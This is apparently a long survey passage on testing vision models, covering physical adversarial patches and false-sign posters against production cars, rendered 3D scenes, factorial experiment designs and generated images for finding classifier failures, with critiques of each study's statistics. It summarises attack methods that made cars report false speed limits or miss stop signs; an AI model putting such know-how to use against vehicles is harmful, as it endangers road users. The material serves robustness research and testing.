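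The tests used two clean signs and twelve with optimised patches, but none with plain stickers of the same size, so it is unclear how much of the effect on Car 2 came from the optimised pattern. Car 2 may miss any stop sign with enough of its surface covered, which would be a more worrying fault than a weakness to one particular pattern.

The paper estimates that its results apply to at least 33.2% of the cars with sign recognition sold in the US in 2023. This estimate is too generous because it counts all sales of five brands. The team tested only four models, each from a different brand, and a brand may use different cameras or software in its other models. The paper also doesn't name the models it tested, so owners can't find out whether theirs is the vulnerable one.

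The rooftop signs weren't on any map, so the tests measured the camera system alone. A car that also takes speed limits from a map might be harder to fool on a public road. The tests also left out attacks that change one sign into another, which Morgulis and colleagues had tried. Whether such an attack works on a car with spatial memory depends on whether the system keeps the first reading or replaces it with a later one.

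### Making production cars report false signs

If one false detection is enough, appearing attacks should work better on production cars than hiding attacks, and the published tests so far are consistent with this. *Intriguing Properties of Diffusion Models* (2023) reports that a Tesla Model 3 detected 73% of a set of printed images as stop signs. The images came from a text-to-image generator.

In *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025) showed 121 participants images made by this method. When the image contained the word "STOP", 68% saw a real stop sign in it, compared with 26% when it did not. An image that most people also take for a stop sign is closer to a forged sign than to an adversarial patch.

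Ma and colleagues also used a text-to-image generator, but added an optimisation step and steered the images towards logos, graffiti and other things people expect to see at the roadside. Only 21% of participants mistook the images for real signs. The team printed them as posters 60 centimetres square and tested them on two production cars from leading brands. One poster was meant to make a car report a 5 km/h speed limit, and another a "Children Crossing" sign. The team drove past each poster ten times per scenario, with it straight ahead or off to the side, while an observer in the back seat watched the displays. After each run they moved the car away to clear its memory. The attack succeeded in 97% of runs.

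This is the opposite of the result for hiding attacks, and spatial memorisation offers a good explanation. But the two studies used different attacks, and Ma and colleagues' newer method transferred between academic models much better than the older appearing attacks they compared it with. A direct test would need to use the same method to make a hiding attack and an appearing attack, and try both on the same cars.

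The drives also took place on a sunny afternoon. In separate tests on a research detector, the team's false stop sign worked in 85.4% of frames in sunshine and 47.8% at night. Ma and colleagues expect that spatial memorisation would still bring system-level success to 100% at night, but they didn't test this on production cars.

### From a wrong report to a wrong manoeuvre

All these tests recorded what the car reported. Whether a self-driving car would stop depends on later stages of its software. Tracking links detections across frames, planning chooses a path and speed, and control converts the plan into steering and braking. An early error can disappear during these stages or affect braking. For example, an altered stop sign delayed automatic braking in a simulation reported in *Mitigation of Camouflaged Adversarial Attacks in Autonomous Vehicles* (Romano Martinez, Carter and colleagues,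 2025).

Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, followed hiding attacks through all these stages. They filmed patched stop signs at distances of up to 45 metres, measured how often detectors found them, and fed detections at those rates into a simulated car's tracking, planning and control software. The car never ran a stop sign in ten runs at each of three speeds, even with a patch that had a success rate of 71.2% per frame. At 30 mph, the car needed about 15 metres to brake. With one of the SIB patches, the detector still found the sign in 90.4% of frames between 15 and 20 metres, which was early enough for the car to stop.

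The 71.2% figure is misleading. It is an average over nine distance ranges for an RP2 patch on the detector YOLOv2. In the five ranges beyond 20 metres, YOLOv2 never found the clean sign either. Between 10 and 20 metres, it found the patched sign slightly more often than the clean one. The patch reduced detection only within the last 10 metres, when it was too late to matter, so the zero violations with this patch are weak evidence of the later software's ability to correct errors. The same detection rates also inflate RP2's white-box average of 56.8% in the table above.

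The simulation also dropped detections at random, frame by frame. A real patch may cause longer unbroken runs of misses, which are harder for tracking to bridge. When the team redesigned the attacks to account for the sign's apparent size at each distance and for the braking distance, the violation rate rose by around 70 percentage points. The later tests on production cars didn't include this redesigned attack because it had not been shown to transfer to other models. The 6.67% success rate therefore comes from attacks that were not designed to work throughout a car's approach to a sign.

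False signs must also be detected at the right time to affect driving. In Ma and colleagues' simulations, the SIB poster and two older false stop signs never made the car stop, while their own sign made it stop in all ten runs. In their outdoor comparison, a detector recognised the SIB poster only from about 15 metres, but theirs from as far as 30 metres. A car may detect a sign in time to show it on the dashboard but too late to react. SysAA doesn't account for timing, so a high score doesn't mean that the car will brake.

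*Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) cites the 2023 result as a reason to test attacks on real hardware and to include the vehicle's reactions. It also cites work in which patches on the road surface made automated lane-centring systems leave the lane before a driver could react. Steering may be more exposed than sign recognition because it responds to the camera continuously. In *Beyond Crash* (2026), an attacker's vehicle drove ahead of the victim's and displayed patches that changed as the victim's vehicle responded. In simulation, this led the victim's vehicle to the attacker's chosen destination on 34 of 39 routes. The researchers also tried the attack on a small model car, but not on a production car.

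Morgulis and colleagues describe older experiments on a Tesla by Tencent's Keen Security Lab. The lab set off the car's automatic wipers by showing noise on a screen in front of it. The lab also found that stickers on the road could make the car detect a false lane, though it had not demonstrated this in real driving conditions.

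## Rendered scenes as designed experiments

The team on the car park roof could not add rain or dusk while keeping the car, the sign and the patch the same. With a 3D renderer, the tester describes a scene in numbers, such as an object's angle or a lamp's brightness, and can change one at a time. As with patches in reconstructed places, the results are useful only if the model responds to a render much as it would to a photograph. The sim-to-real gap is the difference between the model's behaviour on synthetic inputs and on the real inputs they represent.

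### From a 3D object to a test result

Leclerc, Salman and colleagues (2021), in *3DB*, describe open-source software from MIT and Microsoft Research that automates such experiments. The tester works through five steps:

1. Collect 3D objects that the vision model ought to recognise, and environments to put them in.
2. Choose the scene factors and their ranges, for example rotation through a full circle. The software makes some changes in the 3D scene and others, such as added noise, in the finished image.
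3. Choose a search policy, the rule that decides which combinations to render.
4. Load the vision model, which the software then runs on every render.
5. Break down the recorded results by object, factor or combination of factors.

As an example, they tested ResNet-18, a small image classifier with 69.8% accuracy on ImageNet, on 3D objects from 16 ImageNet classes. Rendering an image with a complex background took about 15 seconds, but the team produced around 100 images per second by dividing the work among many processors.

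### Backgrounds, animal skins and coffee

For the background study, the team placed the objects in panoramic images of real places, at random positions, angles and sizes. Among 20 of these environments, average accuracy on a grey pier was a fifth of that in a factory yard. The background affected accuracy much more for the orange and the lemon than for the tennis ball.

Leclerc and colleagues then rendered a coffee mug in all 408 of their environments. The classifier did best in front of skies, fields and mountains, and worst indoors and in cities. If it had used the surroundings as a clue, it should have done best indoors, where people keep mugs. They suggest that clutter is the reason, and accuracy did fall as the number of edges in the background rose. On pond and pavement backgrounds, the second most common labels were "birdhouse" and "traffic light", although neither object was in the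 scene.

Each environment also lights the object, so moving the mug from a field to an office changes its shading and reflections as well as its background. To separate these effects, a tester would have to light the mug from one environment and show it in front of another. Using too few renders can also make the results unreliable. A demonstration published with *3DB* draws 20 random renders for each object and background. With that sample size, chance can easily shift an accuracy near 50% by 11 points, so it would partly determine which of the 408 backgrounds rank best and worst.

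Some failures appear only when two factors change together. The classifier was generally very accurate on the orange at double zoom, but it failed at that zoom in one well-lit mountain scene. Averages for zoom or background alone would have hidden the failure.

For the texture study, the team covered eight objects with seven animal skins, such as zebra and crocodile. They looked only at scenes that the classifier had labelled correctly with the original texture. In those scenes, the new texture cut accuracy by 90% to 95%. The labels tended to match the texture rather than the shape, as earlier work with artificially blended pictures had found. One exception was the pitcher, which the classifier most often labelled "vase".

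The size of the drop is hard to interpret without a control. Every scene in the comparison was classified correctly at first, so accuracy could only fall, and some scenes were probably so close to an error that any new surface would have caused one. Testing a set of ordinary mug textures would have measured how much of the drop came from this effect. The match between labels and skins is better evidence that texture matters.

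Another experiment tested how a mug's contents affected its label. A map of accuracy over the mug's surface had shown that the classifier did worst when the inside was visible. Mugs in ImageNet photographs usually contain coffee, so the team filled theirs with mixtures of coffee, milk and water. The label stayed the same for all mixtures at only 20.7% of viewpoints. "Coffee mug" was most likely with coffee inside, while water moved the labels towards "bucket" and milk towards "cup" or "pill bottle". One researcher went from the idea to the result in less than a day.

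### When the 3D object lowers the score

Labelling a mug of milk "cup" is hardly a mistake, and the classifier had already done badly on this mug in a baseline test. For that test, *3DB* rendered each object in an easy pose on a plain white background before the experiments. The table compares some of the baseline results with the same classifier's accuracy on ImageNet photographs of each object's class.

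| Object | Rendered in an easy pose | Real photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Pitcher | 7.9% | 52% |
| Mug | 13.4% | 42% |
| Bowl | 17.5% | 84% |
| Teapot | 47.8% | 80% |
| Shoe | 59.2% | 82% |
| Tennis ball | 100% | 68% |
| Baseball | 100% | 66% |
| Spatula | 76.1% | 18% |

The 13.4% describes only one mug, which may have an unusual shape, a badly modelled glaze or a strong resemblance to a cup, so a tester who concluded from it that the classifier can't recognise mugs could be wrong. It is just as easy to overrate the classifier. Eleven of the 16 objects scored higher than real photographs of their class, probably because a single baseball on a white background, for example, is easier to label than one in a crowded snapshot.

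The paper describes these baseline rates as reasonable, but the rates for the pitcher, the mug and the bowl are worse than that suggests. The comparison between backgrounds is still valid because the same mug appears in all of them, but the absolute scores are weak evidence about mugs in general.

Testers can guard against this by screening their objects first. Alcorn, Li and colleagues (2018) bought about 100 3D objects for *Strike (with) a Pose* and kept the 30 best. Across 36 common views of each object, the classifier Inception-v3 was right 83.23% of the time, compared with 77.45% on ImageNet. Using several objects per class also helps, since a weakness that appears in only one of ten mugs is probably specific to that mug.

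### The same scenes in a real room

Leclerc and colleagues tested whether failures on renders also occur in reality. They built a virtual copy of a studio room and collected eight objects that they had in both physical and digital form. For each object, they picked five renders that ResNet-18 had labelled correctly and five it had mislabelled. They recreated each scene by hand, using a phone app that laid the render over the camera view, and photographed it.

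In 85% of cases, the classifier was right on both the render and the photograph or wrong on both. If the two results were unrelated, the figure would be about 50%, because half of the chosen renders were classified correctly. Unlike *AdvScene*'s headline figure, this one compares each render with its own photograph. It comes from 80 photographs, ten scenes for each of eight objects, so sampling uncertainty gives a range of roughly 76% to 91%.

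Agreement was lower for metallic objects such as the hammer and the drill. Ordinary 3D scanning doesn't capture how metal reflects light and tends to record reflections as part of the object's colour, so the team had adjusted the materials by hand. Agreement was higher for the bowl, the mug and the sandal. The bowl and the mug are therefore more likely to have low baseline scores because the physical objects are also hard for this classifier than because the rendering was poor.

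The check covered one carefully copied room and left out the 408 environments, the animal skins and the liquids. Because it started from renders, it couldn't find failures that occur only in photographs, such as those caused by dirt on the lens. In the conference version of the paper, Leclerc and colleagues add that the method needs high-quality 3D objects and that they mostly tested a single object against a background, which is simpler than a real scene.

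### Full and fractional factorial designs

The orange that failed at one zoom level in one place is an example of an interaction, which means that the effect of one factor depends on the setting of another. Suppose a classifier has these accuracies on an object:

| | Plain background | Busy background |
|---|---|---|
| Near | 90% | 88% |
| Far | 85% | 30% |

If the tester starts with the near, plain scene and changes one factor at a time, distance lowers the figure by 5 points and the background lowers it by 2. The tester would then expect about 83% with both changes, but the real figure is 30%. A full factorial design avoids this mistake by testing every combination.

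The number of combinations grows quickly as factors are added. Testing every combination of eight factors with two settings each takes 2⁸ = 256 runs, as ReliaSoft's *Experiment Design and Analysis Reference* notes. A run here is one combination of settings, which the tester can render many times with small random variations. A fractional factorial design uses a carefully chosen subset of the combinations, such as one eighth, or 2⁸⁻³ = 32 runs.

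To build such a design, the tester writes the two settings of each factor as −1 and +1. Let the factors be light (A), rotation (B), camera height (C), occlusion (D), zoom (E), texture (F), blur (G) and background (H). The 32 runs contain every combination of the first five. Multiplication gives the settings of the other three:

F = ABC, G = ABD, H = BCDE

In a run with A = +1, B = −1 and C = −1, for example, F is +1. The main effect of a factor is the average result of the 16 runs in which it is +1 minus the average of the other 16. The tester calculates the interaction of A and B in the same way, after grouping the runs by the sign of AB.

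The saving has a cost. Multiplying both sides of F = ABC by C gives CF = AB, because C² is always 1. Multiplying G = ABD by D gives DG = AB. The three products therefore divide the 32 runs into the same two halves. If accuracy differs between the halves, the cause could be light with rotation, camera height with texture, or occlusion with blur, and no analysis of these runs can tell which. The complete list of two-factor interactions that the tester can no longer separate is:

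- AB, CF and DG
- AC and BF
- AF and BC
- AD and BG
- AG and BD
- CD and FG
- CG and DF

That is 15 of the 28 pairs. The remaining 13 all involve zoom (E) or background (H), and each overlaps only with interactions of three or more factors. A tester who suspects that certain factors interact should therefore assign them to E and H.

Statisticians call this a resolution IV design. According to *Fractional Factorial Designs*, a guide from the statistics software maker JMP, main effects in such a design do not overlap with each other or with two-factor interactions, but two-factor interactions may overlap with one another. NIST adds that main effects overlap, at worst, with three-factor interactions. The designs therefore depend on what ReliaSoft calls the sparsity of effects, the assumption that a few main effects and low-order interactions usually account for the results.

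This assumption is riskier for a neural network than for the industrial processes to which engineers usually apply it, because a network may fail under a narrow combination of conditions. Testing only two settings per factor also leaves the values in between unchecked. A classifier that recognises a mug at 0 and 90 degrees may still fail at 45.

Rendering is also fast. At 100 images per run, the full design needs 25,600 images, which Leclerc and colleagues' set-up could produce in about four minutes. A tester with that much computing power has little reason to run only an eighth of the design. Fractional designs are more useful when each run means setting up a scene by hand and photographing it.

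### Missing capability and missing invariance

Sarkar (2026), in *Synthetic Designed Experiments for Diagnosing Vision Model Failures*, uses designed experiments to decide what training data a model needs. The framework distinguishes two faults. A model has a missing capability if it fails under a condition that its training data lacked, such as buses seen from behind. Adding images of that condition should fix the fault. A model has a missing invariance if its output depends on something irrelevant to the task, such as where the bus appears in the frame. For this fault, Sarkar proposes training on pairs of images that differ only in the irrelevant factor, with a penalty if the model represents the two differently.

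To find the faults, the tester calculates the model's error (its loss) on each image and applies analysis of variance to one factor at a time:

F = variation between the average losses at different settings / variation within each setting

A value near 1 means that the factor makes no more difference than chance would.

Sarkar tested this by planting faults in small models. In the first experiment, a network was trained on 30,000 simple images to distinguish squares, ellipses and hearts. Each shape appeared only in its own third of the frame, and the images covered only five of 40 orientations. On balanced images, the network's accuracy was 49.9%. The analysis gave F-statistics of 45.9 for orientation and 2.1 for horizontal position, both statistically significant. Sarkar reports that the analysis identified both planted faults.

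The position result is weaker than it sounds, because size, which had no planted fault, had a higher F (5.8) and should also have counted as a missing invariance under the framework's rule. The method is also poorly suited to this kind of shortcut, because the fault is an interaction between shape and position, which an analysis of one factor at a time mostly misses. A network that judges shape purely by position is right about only one of the three shapes at each position, so its average loss is about the same at every position. Sarkar acknowledges that cases with strong interactions may need a fuller analysis.

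The next step was to retrain the network with 3,000 additional images.

| Additional training images | Accuracy afterwards |
|---|---|
| None | 49.9% |
| Chosen from the diagnosis, with the penalty | 75.1% |
| Chosen from the diagnosis, without the penalty | 79.0% |
| Random | 82.4% |
| All factors varied widely | 85.1% |

Images chosen based on the diagnosis helped a great deal, but randomly chosen images helped more. Sarkar treats the last two rows as ideal references because those images came from a balanced collection covering every condition. But anyone with a renderer can produce such a collection, so random sampling is a realistic alternative. In a second experiment, on outlining objects in simple scenes, random images again did at least as well as those chosen based on the diagnosis.

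The penalty reduced the model's dependence on the background there, but F for camera angle rose from 2.2 to 134.5, a side effect Sarkar calls sensitivity transfer. The rise may look worse than it is, because F is a ratio. Once a model makes almost no errors, even a tiny difference in performance between camera angles can produce a large F.

A third experiment tested whether the analysis can expose a faulty image generator. In one version, changing an object's drawing style also changed its size. F for style rose from 2.4 to 7.1, as expected, but F for shape fell from 8.7 to 4.6 although the fault didn't involve shape. Because F also shifted substantially for an unrelated factor, the rise for style is weak evidence that the analysis detected the fault. Detecting such faults matters for generative image models, which separate factors less cleanly than renderers do.

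None of this tests the efficiency of fractional designs. The paper proposes eight runs for five factors, but its first two experiments analyzed 5,000 and 400 balanced images. Sarkar also mislabels the eight-run plan as resolution IV. The plan sets D = AB, so the main effect of D can't be separated from the interaction of A and B. Rocke (2025), in *Fractional Factorial Designs*, works through another eight-run plan for five factors, in which every main effect overlaps with at least one two-factor interaction.

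### Random sampling, grids and optimisation

Factorial designs choose scenes on a sparse grid. Random sampling instead draws each factor from its range, which gives an unbiased estimate of average accuracy over those ranges. It also finds moderately rare failures without guidance. If 1% of the space causes errors, 300 random renders will include at least one error with probability 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 95%.

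Alcorn and colleagues measured how much an object's pose affects a classifier's accuracy by rendering 30 objects, mostly vehicles and street furniture, at random rotations and positions in front of the camera. For the median object, Inception-v3 was right in only 3.09% of poses. It scored 83.23% on the same objects in common views, so bad 3D models can't explain the low accuracy.

That figure isn't an error rate for traffic, because the samples gave flipped school buses the same weight as upright ones and included distances far beyond those of the common views, which made many objects small in the frame. The classifier's sensitivity to small changes is more relevant to ordinary driving. When objects started in poses it classified correctly, the smallest rotation found to cause an error was typically 8 to 10 degrees. But those starting poses were also random and may already have been close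 to an error. Ball-shaped objects were much less affected, and Leclerc and colleagues found the same for tennis balls and baseballs.

Alcorn and colleagues report that 99.9% of the poses that Inception-v3 misclassified with high confidence also fooled another classifier, AlexNet. But AlexNet misclassified 99.67% of random poses, so the 99.9% figure is almost no evidence that failures transfer between the models. Retraining AlexNet on failed poses cut its error on the 30 objects to 6.7%, but its error on seven new objects from the same classes was still 89.2%. A developer who retrains a model on rendered failures therefore needs to test it on new 3D objects.

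A grid makes matched comparisons easier than random sampling does. In the coffee experiment, the tester could compare all the liquids from the same viewpoint. But grids quickly become large. Eight factors with five settings each give 390,625 combinations. A grid can also miss failures between its settings. If it rotates objects in steps of 30 degrees, it can miss failures that a turn of 10 degrees would reveal.

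Optimisation uses earlier results to choose the next scene. Alcorn and colleagues searched for poses that would make a classifier give an object a chosen wrong label. They started from the best of 300 random poses and continued for 100 steps with one of three methods. Further random search produced the chosen label in 78% of trials for the median object and label. The second method changed each pose parameter slightly, measured the effect on the classifier's score and moved in the best direction, which raised the rate to 92%. The third calculated that direction through a special renderer and reached only 32%, but the renderer's lower image quality makes the comparison unfair.

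Even the gap between 78% and 92% is partly due to the paper comparing the methods at equal numbers of steps. With nine parameters and two renders for each, the second method needs at least 18 renders per step, whereas random search needs one. Random search might have closed some of the gap with an equal number of renders.

Random sampling is best for estimating an average, a grid for comparing settings, and optimisation for finding a particular failure. Like the wet nights rendered too often in the first section, optimised scenes are not a representative sample, so the share of them that fail does not estimate the overall failure rate. A sensible order is to sample at random first, optimise from the worst scenes, and then run a small grid around each failure to see which factors are necessary for it.

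### Viewpoint tests on current models

The classifiers in *3DB* and *Strike (with) a Pose* are old, so their scores don't represent those of current models. Newer tests suggest that viewpoint still matters, at least for robots. *G³VLA* (2026) re-rendered 500 demonstrations of robot tasks from 16 camera positions and trained two control models on them. A standard model completed 86.1% of tasks from those positions and 80.6% from eight new ones. A version with added information about 3D geometry fell only from 89.1% to 87.0%. These losses are far smaller than those in *Strike (with) a Pose*, but the control models had trained on 16 viewpoints and the test didn't turn objects upside down.

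Averages over objects can still hide poor results on particular ones. *Evaluating Foundation Models' 3D Understanding Through Multi-View Correspondence Analysis* (2025) compared how well current image encoders (networks that turn pictures into features for other software) performed as the viewpoint changed. DINOv3 was generally the best, but for coat racks and guitar stands it was among the worst at extreme viewpoints.

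*MultiView-Bench* (2026) tests whether vision-language models can combine several views of a 3D scene into one consistent layout. It has five main task types with 100 examples each, and 20 further types that vary the conditions in a controlled way. The paper proposes it as a test that models should pass before people use them for 3D modelling and mechanical engineering. A model deployed in 3D modelling software also receives rendered images, so the sim-to-real gap should be much smaller than for a robot or a car.

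## Generated and edited images as tests

A text-to-image model can produce a picture from a sentence such as "a small orange minivan in a snowy forest", while a renderer can show only objects that someone has modelled in 3D. Most text-to-image models are diffusion models, which learn to remove noise from pictures and can then turn pure noise into a picture that fits a description. They give the tester less control than a renderer does, so the picture may lack the minivan, show a different vehicle or contain artefacts, which are traces of the generation process that can cause errors by themselves.

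An image editor changes part of a real photograph or scan. If it changes one attribute and leaves the rest as unchanged as possible, the result is a counterfactual image, such as a patient's chest X-ray as a different scanner might have recorded it.

With either tool, a complete test takes six steps:

1. Propose a condition, such as a crayfish in a net.
2. Generate or edit images that show it.
3. Run the model under test on them.
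4. Group the errors to see what they have in common.
5. Check that the images show what their labels say.
6. Look for the same failure in real images.

Most of the effort in published studies goes into the first four steps, but a tester needs the last two to establish that a failure comes from the model rather than the images.

### Letting the errors suggest the conditions

Wiles, Albuquerque and Gowal (2022), in *Discovering Bugs in Vision Models using Off-the-shelf Image Generation and Captioning*, automated most of this process for a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. They began with a plain prompt, "a realistic photograph of a fly (insect)", and collected the generated images that the classifier got wrong. A program grouped these by wrong label and visual similarity, and a captioning model described each group. The program then generated new images from the descriptions. A description z counts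 as a discovered failure if the classifier errs more often on images made from it than on images made from the object's name alone:

P(f(x) ≠ y | y, z) > P(f(x) ≠ y | y)

Here x is a generated image, y is the object named in the prompt, and f(x) is the classifier's label. Finally, the program tested each sentence of the description separately to find the one responsible.

In the table, a serious error means that none of the classifier's top three labels belongs to the same family of objects as the correct label. The last two columns give the share of images that received one particular wrong label.

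| Object and added sentence | Serious errors, plain prompt | Serious errors, with sentence | Wrong label | Plain prompt | With sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persian cat, "the background is green" | 0.11% | 0.64% | snow leopard | 0.00022% | 0.0032% |
| Fly, "it is on a flower" | 0.48% | 4.11% | bee | 0.0014% | 0.72% |
| Crayfish, "it is in a net" | 0.93% | 6.31% | chainlink fence | 0.00047% | 1.73% |

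A net in the image makes the classifier 3,721 times as likely to answer "chainlink fence", but the ratio is that large only because the error almost never happens without a net. Wiles and colleagues had to generate 9.1 million images of Persian cats to measure the lowest rate in the table. The error rates on generated images also don't carry over to photographs. On real ImageNet test images, the classifier's error rates were 16% for the cat, 8% for the fly and 18% for the crayfish. Wiles and colleagues suspect that the rates are lower on generated images because the generator produces typical, easy views.

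The search can also overlook serious failures. When the team tried Persian cats in snow, serious errors rose to 8.15%, far more than with the green background the search had found. A search that starts from plain prompts depends on what the generator tends to draw, which can differ greatly from nature. About 9% of the generated crayfish were blue, compared with an estimated one in 10,000 real ones.

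The team repeated two of the tests with images from other sources to rule out a quirk of one generator. The classifier labelled none of DALL·E 2's 30 images of flies "bee", but it gave that label to nine of the 30 images of flies on flowers. The same searches on Google Images gave none and two. In the crayfish searches, the number of photographs labelled "chainlink fence" rose from none to four. With 30 photographs per search, chance could explain either increase in the Google Images results.

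They also ran a larger check on 36 other discovered failures, using the first 100 photographs for each search and five copies of ResNet-50. For six of the 36, the predicted error occurred and was more common under the added condition. The classifiers labelled 1.1% of robins and 10.3% of flying robins as hummingbirds, and 5.8% of jeeps and 21.9% of jeeps parked in snow as snowplows. For the other 30, no photograph received the predicted wrong label. Many of those errors were too rare to show up in 100 photographs, but some weren't. For example, the classifier had labelled 75% of generated white envelopes with a red dot as ping-pong balls. Either the search returned few such envelopes, or that failure occurs mainly in generated images.

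### Searching a list of conditions

A manufacturer that has written down an operational design domain can search it directly for systematic errors. *Identification of Systematic Errors of Image Classifiers on Rare Subgroups* (Metzen, Hutmacher and colleagues, 2023) does this with a method called PromptAttack. The tester lists values for several scene factors, and a template turns each combination into a prompt. For minivans, the factors were viewpoint, size, colour, weather and background, which gave 18,720 combinations.

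They tested 1,230 of these, chosen by combinatorial testing. For any three of the five factors, every combination of values appears in at least one tested prompt. For example, at least one prompt combines a rear view, orange paint and snow with some size and background. Combinatorial testing aims to try every small combination, whereas a fractional factorial design aims to estimate the effect of each factor. With 16 images per prompt, the search took 19,680 images instead of the roughly 300,000 needed to test every prompt. It can still miss a failure that requires four or five particular values, because it tries only 6.6% of the full combinations.

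PromptAttack ranks the combinations by the median confidence in the wrong label over the 16 images, so one or two badly drawn minivans can't push a combination to the top. The highest-ranked prompt for "snowplow" described a small orange minivan seen from behind in a snowy forest. VGG16 labelled 25% of such images "snowplow". On another classifier, ViT-B/16, the team changed one factor at a time, always with a rear view:

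| Change to the rear view of a minivan | Labelled "snowplow" |
|---|---|
| None | 0% |
| Small | 0% |
| Orange | 0% |
| Forest background | 0% |
| Snowy weather | 3% |
| All four | 30% |

A tester who varied one factor at a time would have found almost nothing. Metzen and colleagues offer a plausible explanation. Snowplows are more often orange and more often in snow than minivans are, and a rear view hides the plow that would distinguish the two.

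Naming the conditions in the prompt also makes the generator produce rare ones more often. The team generated 40,000 images from the prompt "An image of a car" and used CLIP, a model that scores how well a text fits an image, to sort them into 100 combinations of colour, background and body type. The rarest combinations made up less than 0.01% of the images. When the prompts named all the combinations equally often, each combination made up at least 0.5% of the images, compared with 1% in an ideal even split.

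To check the result on real images, the team selected the 16 photographs from a large web collection that best matched the minivan prompt. VGG16 and ResNet-50 labelled eight of them "snowplow". ConvNeXt-B, a newer classifier, did so for six, although it had made this mistake on only 1% of the generated images. Sixteen photographs are too few to measure an error rate precisely, but six errors are far more than a 1% rate would produce. The drawn road signs in earlier patch tests had exaggerated the danger, whereas these synthetic images evidently understated ConvNeXt-B's susceptibility to the error. The team didn't report a matching set of ordinary minivan photographs, so the check can't show how much the snow, the colour and the viewpoint contributed to the errors.

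The method can also expose discrimination. In a search over generated pictures of people, one classifier labelled up to 25% of the images of older African men with long hair as "ape", while a larger version of the same model mislabelled 3% this way. But testers can't use a generator to find errors on a group it can't depict properly, and groups missing from the classifier's training data may also be missing from the generator's.

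### Images that don't match their labels

A tester knows what the prompt asked for but can't be sure the image shows it. Wiles and colleagues checked 2,000 images generated from simple prompts, ten for each of 200 objects. The object was wrong in 3.95% of the images, and in 1.45% it came from a different family. For example, one prompt for an ocarina produced a maraca. Porcupines were the only objects the generator got wrong systematically.

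The image generator's error rate of 1.45% is higher than the error rates the test is meant to measure. The classifier made serious errors on only 0.11% to 0.93% of the images of cats, flies and crayfish generated from plain prompts. Those three objects must have had fewer bad images than average, but bad images could still account for some of the classifier's apparent errors. Longer prompts probably make this problem worse. For example, a request for a saltshaker with a slice of lemon on its side produced a lemon and no saltshaker.

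Mislabeled images make up a larger share of a classifier's failures than of the full generated set. Suppose that 1% of 10,000 generated images show the wrong object, and that the classifier errs on 4% of the valid ones. It will make 396 real errors and about 100 apparent errors on the mislabeled images. About 20% of the failures will then have wrong labels, compared with 1% of the full set. The mislabeled images also count as errors for every other classifier, which makes failures appear to transfer between classifiers. When Wiles and colleagues built a set of 12,332 images that had fooled one ResNet-50, a copy trained with a different seed failed on 78% of them. Some of that agreement may come from bad labels.

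A more recent human check shows that validity is hard to summarize in a single number. *DILLEMA* (Baresi, Hu and colleagues, 2025) generates altered versions of existing photographs. A captioning model describes the photograph, a language model proposes changes that shouldn't affect the correct answer, and a diffusion model redraws the scene within the original outlines. Five people judged each image. Only one of 300 randomly chosen images (0.3%) no longer matched its label, but among 100 images that ResNet-18 got wrong, 17.3% no longer did.

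The two figures can't both be right for the same set of images. ResNet-18 got 53.29% of the altered images wrong, and if 17.3% of those were invalid, then at least 9.2% of all the images were. A random sample of 300 should have contained about 28 invalid images, not one. The two groups of judges answered different kinds of question, which may explain the conflict. In the paper's own illustration, the program also turns a yellow bird blue. Many ImageNet labels are bird species, which people often tell apart by colour, so a classifier may be right to change its answer. The paper's claim that its images raised error rates about fifteenfold isn't usable. Its starting error rate for ResNet-18 is 5.26%, whereas *3DB* reported 69.8% accuracy on ImageNet, or about 30% error, for the same type of classifier.

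The team applied the same method to driving scenes and asked people whether the important objects were still visible. Nearly all the roads and all the vehicles were, but only 11 of 13 pedestrians were. The tested model's accuracy on pedestrians fell from 72% on the original scenes to 38% on the altered ones, and part of that drop may reflect pedestrians missing from the images rather than mistakes by the model.

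People can confirm that a picture shows a dog, but they can't rule out artefacts, because an unnatural texture that a person ignores may still mislead a network. Redrawing each photograph from its unchanged caption would be a simple way to measure how many errors the redrawing causes on its own. Baresi and colleagues acknowledge that artefacts could explain some of the failures, but rely on the human judgements to argue that most are real. PromptAttack provides better evidence that the failures it found are real. ConvNeXt-B recognised 99% of the snowy minivans that were difficult for VGG16, so almost all of those images must have shown recognisable minivans.

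### Filters that favour one kind of failure

Since most generated images are easy, some testers keep only those that a few existing models misclassify. For *ImageNet-D*, Zhang, Pan and colleagues (2024) used Stable Diffusion to generate images pairing each of 113 kinds of object with each of 468 backgrounds, 47 textures and 32 materials. A large version of CLIP was right 94% to 96% of the time on the full pool, compared with 74.6% on ImageNet photographs, so an unusual background alone evidently caused few errors.

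The team then kept only the images that three versions of CLIP and an ordinary ResNet-50 all got wrong. People removed invalid and poor images, leaving 4,835. Workers on a crowdsourcing site checked the labels, with 91% agreement. ResNet-101 had 67.7% accuracy on ImageNet and only 12.6% on this set.

Selection alone could produce a drop as large as ResNet-101's 55 points, so the full drop can't be attributed to strange backgrounds and materials. The evidence comes from Zhang and colleagues, who also selected ordinary ImageNet photographs by keeping those that the same kind of model panel got wrong, then tested three models that had taken no part in the selection.

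| Model | All ImageNet photographs | ImageNet-D | ImageNet photographs selected for failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP (ViT-B/16) | 68.0% | 21.9% | 11.1% |
| LLaVA | 79.3% | 49.7% | 41.4% |
| MiniGPT-4 | 88.8% | 72.0% | 65.2% |

The selected photographs were harder than the generated images for all three models. This doesn't prove that the generated images are easier, because selecting images that models got wrong may also have selected more mislabeled ones. It does show that selection can produce a large drop in performance without any new background or material.

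Filtering also biases the results against models similar to those used to choose the images. An image that fools three versions of CLIP is likely to fool a fourth, while an image that fools only an unrelated model is never included. LLaVA, a vision-language model, uses CLIP's image encoder, so the filter partly explains why it scored only 49.7% when guessing would give 50%. The test was also unusual because LLaVA had to choose between the correct label and the wrong label that CLIP scored highest.

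Training on generated images gives some idea of how much of their difficulty is specific to them. The team fine-tuned ResNet-18 on generated images that the four models had labelled correctly. Its accuracy rose by 19 points on ImageNet-D but by less than five on ObjectNet, a set of real photographs with unusual backgrounds and viewpoints. Training on extra ImageNet photographs also produced most of the ObjectNet gain. Much of what the classifier learned from the generated images, whether their look or their particular combinations, therefore helped only on generated images.

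The tested models are now old. LLaVA-NeXT, the newest model in *ImageNet-D*, scored 64.8%, below the 72.0% of its predecessor LLaVA-1.5, although LLaVA-NeXT does better on other benchmarks. Baresi and colleagues published a year later but tested ResNets, a design from 2015. The methods still apply to current models, but the error rates need to be measured again. The rates of bad images do too, because newer generators probably follow prompts more faithfully than those in the studies.

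### Editing a disease out of an X-ray

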